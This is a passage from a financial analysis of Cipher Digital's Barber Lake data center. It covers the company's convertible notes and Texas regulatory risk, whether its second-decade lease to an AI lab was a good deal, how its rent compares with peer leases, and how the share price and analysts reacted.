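| $20 | $260 million | $260 million | nothing |
| $28.35 | $724 million | $724 million | nothing |
| $40 | $1,371 million | $724 million | $647 million |

If the shares stay below $15.31, the capped call expires worthless and Cipher loses the $89.7 million. That loss is equivalent to about 1.8% a year in interest over the six years of the notes.

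From November 5, 2029, Cipher may redeem the notes at face value if its shares have traded above 130% of the conversion price, or about $19.90, for long enough. Holders would then convert their notes, which would be worth more as shares. Holders can also demand cash for their notes on November 1, 2030, two years before the notes mature.

Barber Lake's secured notes fall due two weeks after that date, with an estimated $1.1 billion still to repay, so Cipher might have to find almost $2 billion in one month. Cipher's shares closed at about $5.52 on November 24, 2026, and would have to nearly triple before conversion became worthwhile. If they don't, most holders of the convertible notes will probably ask for their money in 2030.

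The $3 billion valuation reported after the third-quarter results also looks right now that the share price has fallen, although it seemed doubtful at September's price. At $5.52 a share, Cipher would owe Google about $300 million to bring the warrants up to their guaranteed minimum.

Cipher has already agreed to some dilution. Alongside the new notes, it planned to exchange about $165.9 million of older convertible notes for some 40.7 million shares, then worth around $460 million, according to Asianet Newsable. This would increase the number of shares by about a tenth. The older notes presumably had a much lower conversion price, so their holders could probably have claimed most of those shares anyway. The exchange removed some debt, but it is hard to reconcile with Cipher's earlier expectation that it would need no new equity.

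### What Cipher changed for later leases

Cipher now completes 30% to 60% of the design before it signs a lease, according to Asianet Newsable's *CIFR Stock Drops After Q3 Revenue Miss*. By then, engineers have usually settled the main choices about power, cooling and layout, and suppliers can give firmer prices. The tenant can still change its mind, but large unexpected costs should be less common.

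Page also told investors that Cipher orders some important equipment early and is considering agreements under which a tenant would reimburse it for construction work before the final lease is signed. These agreements would protect Cipher if a tenant walked away after Cipher had spent months on a design. He said tenants know costs are rising and have so far been willing to pay more rent as a result.

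These changes are sensible, although they come too late for Barber Lake. They also make Cipher slower to sign leases, and speed was a large part of what it offered AI companies. A rival that still signs before the design is ready might win the tenant, but it would also take on the risk of a cost overrun.

### Could Texas stop the building?

Texas has become less welcoming to data centers. The day before Cipher's August call, Governor Greg Abbott published a letter asking for an audit of the projects waiting to connect to the state's grid. ERCOT, which runs most of that grid, had been about to announce which large projects would be in Batch Zero, the first group it would study together. Page said that because of the letter, Cipher would not get ERCOT's answer that Friday as expected.

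The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, may go further. She won the election on November 3 and wants to pause the construction of new data centers, according to an earlier *Cipher Digital Aktie* article that cites TIKR, a stock research site. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution, and the article found no evidence of how far the plan would go or whether it would cover projects already under way. Cipher's shares fell 20% on November 4 and another 14.6% the next day. The reasons given included worry about stricter Texas rules and a wider fall in AI stocks.

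A pause on new data centers probably wouldn't affect the 300 MW at Barber Lake. The site has a live grid connection, the building is nearly finished, and a tenant has begun to install equipment. The first two halls are due before the new governor takes office in January 2027. A governor would also probably need the legislature or the state's utility regulator to impose a lasting ban, and the Texas constitution restricts retroactive laws and laws that impair contracts. If the state stopped the project, several well-funded companies would probably sue.

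The last three halls are somewhat more exposed because they could still be unfinished when the government changes. A badly drafted pause might hold up an inspection or a permit that one of them still needs. The state could also apply some rules to data centers that are already open, such as higher grid charges or orders to use less power in an emergency. The tenant would bear most of the higher charges if it pays for the electricity, as seems likely.

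Cipher's plans for more buildings are at much greater risk. It wants to add 500 MW at Barber Lake and expected that expansion to be part of Batch Zero. Nearly all its other planned sites are also in Texas, though Ulysses is in Ohio. ERCOT is due to decide on 6.5 GW of data center demand on December 10, according to *Cipher Digital Aktie*.

Page argued in August that delays for new projects make sites with power more valuable. Cipher benefits if investors believe this, but the logic is sound, because if Texas approves fewer data centers, companies that need one soon will have fewer to choose from. Cipher can't gain much from that at Barber Lake for now, because it has already leased out the whole building at agreed rents.

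## Whether Cipher should have waited

Fluidstack has leased all of Barber Lake until about 2036, so in September 2026 Cipher did not urgently need a tenant for the second decade and could have waited another eight or nine years to lease it. When an investor on X argued that Cipher had probably undersold the site, Page replied publicly, and Asianet Newsable reported both sides.

### Page's case and the investor's

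Page's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Tenants pay most for space that will be ready soon. Most leases now under negotiation are for sites due in 12 to 18 months, at the highest rents Cipher has seen.
2. For a site that will be ready in 2030 or later, a large cloud company might offer only enough rent for a 7% to 8% yield on cost, and Cipher would turn that down.
3. The lab offered today's high rents for a lease starting in ten years, which Cipher had never seen before.
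4. A landlord that always waits for higher rents never signs anything, so Cipher was right to accept.

The investor objected that the extra $5.2 billion comes more from the escalator than from higher pricing, and the lab does seem to be paying the same underlying price as Fluidstack. The investor also pointed out that moratoriums and construction delays had pushed up rents for space available now. Cipher might therefore have done better by waiting.

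Page is probably right that tenants pay extra for speed. TeraWulf's lease with Anthropic fits this pattern. The companies announced it in July 2026, and the first capacity is due in the second half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026).

But this helps the investor's case as much as Page's. By 2035, Barber Lake would itself be available to a new tenant within 12 to 18 months, and Cipher could charge whatever such sites were then worth. Page seems to have had this in mind, because he described the alternative as waiting 8.5 years, which is ten years less 18 months. So the disagreement is about whether space will be as scarce in 2035 as it is now.

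His warning about never signing is good advice for the owner of an empty building, who loses rent every month. Cipher would have lost no rent before 2036 by waiting, and would have risked only a fall in rents in the meantime.

Page gave no source for the 7% to 8% yield. If it is right, Cipher had good reason to refuse such offers, since it pays 7.125% interest on Barber Lake's secured notes. But that yield isn't directly comparable with the yield on the lab's lease, because a developer that opens a site in the 2030s has to build at the prices of the time, while the lab will rent a building that Cipher paid for in 2026. If construction costs rise by 3% a year, a building that costs $13 million per megawatt today would cost about $17.5 million in 2036. The lab's first-year rent should leave Cipher about $1.8 million per megawatt after running costs, which is 14% of what Barber Lake cost but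 only about 10% of what a new building would cost by then. The lab's offer was still better than 7% to 8%, but by less than it would appear from Cipher's 15% headline yield.

Page's weakest claim is that the lab will pay today's high rents. Cipher and Fluidstack agreed on rent in September and November 2025, and the lab's terms are supposed to be close to Fluidstack's. If rents have risen since, Cipher has locked in last year's price. Asianet Newsable reports that Cipher now prices new leases to reach a target yield on cost. At a cost of $13 million per megawatt, a 15% yield would require an average rent of about $2.3 million a year per megawatt. Fluidstack pays an average of about $1.85 million over its ten years. Tenants might refuse to pay a quarter more, but Page has said they have so far accepted higher rents as building costs rise.

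Page also said the deal offers "an excellent projected IRR". The IRR, or internal rate of return, is the annual return on the money invested that a project's future income represents. Suppose that Barber Lake costs $2.7 billion and earns $279 million after running costs in its first year, rising by 3% a year. If it earned nothing after Fluidstack left, the IRR would be about 3%. With the lab's ten years added, it would be about 11%, before tax and any refit. The investment therefore depends on the second decade, but the lab's promise accounts for the whole improvement only if nobody else would have rented the building in 2036.

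### How the rent compares with other leases

The closest comparisons are two other 20-year leases that Anthropic signed in 2026 with the former bitcoin miners TeraWulf and Riot. TeraWulf's lease is for a site in Kentucky, and the value of Riot's lease comes from press reports.

| Lease | Total rent | Critical IT load | Average rent per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber Lake, both tenants | $9.1 billion | 207 MW | about $2.2 million |
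| TeraWulf | $19 billion | 401 MW | about $2.4 million |
| Riot | about $9 billion | 191 MW | about $2.4 million |

At TeraWulf's average, Barber Lake would bring in about $700 million more over the twenty years. But Cipher had already fixed the first decade's rent, so it could have negotiated for only part of that in September 2026.

Some of the gap comes from timing. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* (2026), TeraWulf expects to deliver the full 401 MW by early 2028. That is about a year after Barber Lake's last halls are due. If rents rise by 3% a year, starting a year later raises the average rent by 3%, which is more than a third of the gap.

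The escalators could matter more. If TeraWulf's rent also rises by 3% a year, it starts at about $1.76 million per megawatt. If it rises by only 2%, it has to start at about $1.95 million to reach the same total. Barber Lake's first-year rent is about $1.61 million. Landlords prefer to get the money early, so two leases with the same 20-year average can have quite different values.

Running costs could greatly change the comparison with TeraWulf. Cipher expects to keep about 81% to 86% of its rent after paying for services, insurance and property taxes. If TeraWulf's tenant pays nearly all of those costs separately, TeraWulf earns almost 30% more per megawatt than Cipher, instead of 8% more. If TeraWulf has to provide more services than Cipher, it might earn less.

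TeraWulf also plans to spend less on its building. SiliconANGLE reports that the company put the cost at $3 billion to $4 billion, or about $7.5 million to $10 million per megawatt. Cipher's estimate for Barber Lake was similar before the change orders, so TeraWulf's may rise too.

Cipher's rent looks ordinary or slightly low for 2026, which falls short of the peak rates Page claims. But the other landlords are renting out space that opens within two years, and no published lease is a good comparison for one that begins in 2036.

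Labs have kept signing long leases since then. CoinLab's *Hut 8 signs 18-year, $7.2B AI data center lease* (2026) reports that the former miner Hut 8 announced an 18-year contract with a leading AI developer in December 2026. If Cipher had waited a few months, it might well have found another lab that wanted space, though perhaps not space that far in the future.

### Cipher had already sold most of the upside

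Waiting would not have left Cipher free to lease the building to someone else, because Fluidstack could have used the two five-year options that Cipher Mining disclosed in 2025 and stayed at the contract rent. This weakens the best argument for waiting, which is that a landlord who is free to find a new tenant can charge more if rents rise.

Suppose, for example, that the contract rent for 2036 is $450 million, and that the market rent for a building like Barber Lake is equally likely to be $650 million, $450 million or $200 million. Fluidstack uses its options unless it can rent more cheaply elsewhere.

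| Market rent in 2036 | Building free to re-let | Fluidstack has its options | The lab is committed and pays | The lab is committed but may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: $650 million | $650 million | $450 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| Middle: $450 million | $450 million | $450 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| Low: $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $450 million | $325 million |
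| Average | $433 million | $367 million | $450 million | $408 million |

The last column assumes that if rents are low, the lab has a 50% chance of failing, and that if it fails, Cipher has to re-let the building for $200 million. This seems more realistic than assuming the lab always pays, because an AI lab is most likely to get into trouble when demand for AI computing is weak.

If Cipher had been free to re-let the building, waiting would have been a reasonable gamble. On average, Cipher would have earned slightly less by waiting than by extending the lease with a perfectly reliable lab, and slightly more than by extending it with a risky one. A landlord more optimistic about rents would have preferred to wait.

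But Cipher was choosing between Fluidstack's options and the lab's commitment, and in this example waiting never leaves it with more rent. When rents are high or in the middle, both arrangements bring in $450 million. When rents are low, the lab's commitment brings in more on average, even allowing for the chance that the lab fails. Waiting could have earned Cipher more if Fluidstack had gone out of business before 2036 and its options had ended, leaving Cipher free to re-let at a high rent. Otherwise, the investor's complaint applies to the 2025 lease, in which Cipher gave Fluidstack those options.

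With these invented numbers, signing raises Cipher's average rent by between $42 million and $83 million in the first year. If that increase then grows by 3% a year for a decade, it is worth roughly $110 million to $220 million today at a 10% discount rate. The earlier estimate of $240 million, which used different assumptions, is slightly above the top of this range.

News since September has made high rents somewhat more likely, at least for a while. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US midterm election* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) quotes the analyst Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, who estimated that the Texas election result immediately exposes about 13 GW of planned data centers. Johnson expects projects with "power, permits and steel" to continue, and those with power but no state environmental permits to slip by 12 to 18 months. These delays should help landlords with finished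 sites in 2027 and 2028. Whether a pause would still affect rents in 2036 is much less clear, since governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has described it as lasting until the legislature acts.

Page prefers steady income. In 金融界's account of the November call, he compared Cipher's work to building highways for AI and collecting tolls for decades. An indebted company has good reason to prefer it. Cipher would benefit from a rent of $650 million in 2036, but a rent of $200 million might leave it unable to repay a loan.

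### Will a 2026 building suit the computers of 2036?

Rents at Barber Lake could be low in 2036 even if AI companies still need more computing, because the building may be out of date. It has already needed expensive changes before opening, with reported change orders of about $2 million per megawatt. Ten years of new chips could require much bigger changes.

The land, the grid connection and most of the building's outer structure should keep their value. The equipment inside the halls is less likely to. If future computers pack more power into each rack, the same 207 MW will supply fewer racks, and part of the floor may stand empty. That wouldn't necessarily reduce the rent Cipher collects, because the parties price the building by the megawatt. But Cipher might have to replace electrical and cooling systems that still work.

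The lab's commitment gives Cipher some protection, because a new tenant in 2036 could demand a lower rent or an expensive refit for an old building. The lab has already promised to lease the building on agreed economic terms, and it has ten years to plan its computers around it. In return, Cipher has probably lost the chance to raise the rent to pay for a refit, unless the follow-on lease allows it.

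A refit at a fifth of the original price would cost about $410 million, and Cipher hasn't said who would pay for it. If the parties split the cost as they did the 2026 overruns, Cipher would pay about $385 million, or more than ten months of the lab's first-year rent. If the lab paid for everything beyond routine repairs, the follow-on lease would be worth considerably more. The difference between those two outcomes is larger than any plausible error in the rent comparison.

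Constellation Research made a related point about TeraWulf, that its 20-year lease depends on Anthropic still being around and much larger by the end, and that 20 years is a long time at the speed AI is developing. Barber Lake depends more on such an assumption, because the lab won't start paying rent until TeraWulf's lease is nearly half over.

### Was the extension payment for the overruns?

If the lab's promise was worth having, whether Cipher made a good deal depends on what it gave up in return. The tenants may have wanted expensive changes and offered ten more years of rent instead of paying for most of them.

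Cipher Digital's announcement gives this reading some support. The company described the Fluidstack amendment as "coupled with" the lab's commitment, and said the three companies agreed on the cost split "in connection with" the amendment and change orders. In November, Cipher's chief financial officer likewise presented the added spending as an investment in a more valuable contract. If this was a trade, the lab may have received its discount in construction costs, which would explain why it seems to have received none on its rent for committing so early.

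Cipher says the September agreements added about $130 million to its own spending on the building. The new schedule may also cost it $50 million to $110 million in rent by the end of March 2027, although some of the delay might have happened anyway and Cipher may collect that rent later. The total cost was therefore between $130 million and $240 million. In the re-letting example, the lab's promise was worth $110 million to $220 million, so if Cipher made a trade, it looks roughly fair on these figures.

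The deal would look much worse if the original lease required Fluidstack to pay for the changes it ordered. Cipher would then have given up most or all of the $359.3 million it agreed to bear, for something probably worth less. If the original lease already made Cipher responsible for those costs, Cipher gave up very little and did well to get anything in return. Northland's complaint that Cipher's cost estimates were too aggressive suggests at least some of the overrun was Cipher's own responsibility.

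The three companies may also have settled several matters at once. Fluidstack had to agree to any change in its lease, including the end of its options, so it would have been convenient to negotiate the schedule and the lab's lease at the same time.

The contracts could show whether this was a trade. Strong evidence for one would be a clause letting the lab withdraw if Cipher doesn't pay the first $359.3 million, or an original lease that charged change orders to the tenant. A record showing that the lab had agreed to the second decade before anyone asked for the changes would be strong evidence against one. Without those documents, a trade seems more likely than not, because the tenants asked for changes that cost money now and Cipher received a promise that costs the lab nothing until 2036.

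### What the share price can tell us

Cipher's shares rose by as much as 3.8% before the market opened on September 25, according to Asianet Newsable, but closed that day down more than 2%. By early November, they had lost more than half their value.

| Date in 2026 | Share price at the close | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | $29.18 | Highest close of the year |
| September 29 | $16.72 | Two trading days after the extension |
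| October 12 | about $13.00 | Day before the convertible notes |
| October 13 | $11.34 | Cipher proposes the notes |
| November 2 | $6.86 | Third-quarter results |
| November 5 | about $5.55 | Two days after the Texas election |
| November 20 | $5.43 | End of a week in which the shares lost 20.8% |

The fall in Cipher's share price on September 25 is weak evidence against the extension, because Cipher announced the extension together with the overruns and the later schedule. A new contract worth $220 million and an unexpected bill of $359 million would together have reduced the company's late-September market value by about 2%. The shares fell by about that much, but the match is probably a coincidence. Ten days earlier, they had risen 11% in a day, IBTimes Australia reported, so a 2% move could easily have had nothing to do with Barber Lake.

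October's fall had more to do with Cipher itself. On the day it proposed the notes, its shares fell 12.8% while the main US indexes barely moved, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Oct. 13* (2026). Two other bitcoin miners, MARA and CleanSpark, fell 3.5% and 1.5%. Cipher planned to use part of the money from the notes for Barber Lake, so the overruns may well have contributed to the fall. That would be a reason to dislike the cost-sharing agreement, but not the lab's promise to rent the building.

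In November, worry about AI stocks and the Texas election affected the whole industry. Doan and colleagues reported that Nasdaq 100 futures fell 2.2% early on November 4 and that chipmakers' shares fell in Asia. But International Business Times reported around November 6 that Cipher's shares had fallen 62% in a month, the most among the companies that host AI computers. Cipher had a lot of debt, nearly all its sites were in Texas, and most of its rent had yet to begin. Any of these could have made investors more nervous about it.

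By comparison, Hut 8's shares rose 12% after its December lease, CoinLab reports. CoinLab mentions no bill for cost overruns with that contract, so the different reaction is weak evidence of how investors value a second decade at Barber Lake.

### What analysts made of it

Five firms lowered their price targets for Cipher after the third-quarter results, but all still recommended the shares. Asianet Newsable's November 3 report lists the first four targets, and its *WULF, HUT, CIFR Stocks Get Price Target Cuts From Jefferies* lists the last.

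| Firm and analyst | Old target | New target | Published view |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, Richard Choe | $22 | $18 | "Substantially undervalued"; expects the projects to be ready by mid-2027 |
| Northland | $27.50 | $14 | Barber Lake cost more because Cipher rushed its first lease |
| Wells Fargo, Eric Luebchow | $25 | $15 | Few surprises; the possible gains still justify the risk |
| Cantor Fitzgerald, Brett Knoblauch | $19 | $15 | Results much as expected as Cipher moves power from mining to AI |
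| Jefferies, Jonathan Petersen | $12 | $10 | Lower after the midterms and tenants' change orders; likes the mix of tenants |

In these summaries, none of the analysts considers whether Cipher should have waited or values the follow-on lease separately. Only Northland commented on Barber Lake's costs. Jefferies cited tenants' change orders as a reason for adjusting its models of AI infrastructure companies in general.

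The targets deserve some caution. In October, IBTimes Australia reported that Morgan Stanley had lowered its target from $54 to $51.50, when the shares were trading at about $11. Analysts usually set targets for the next twelve months, and over that period, whether Cipher can open the five halls will affect its share price far more than the rent it has agreed for 2036.
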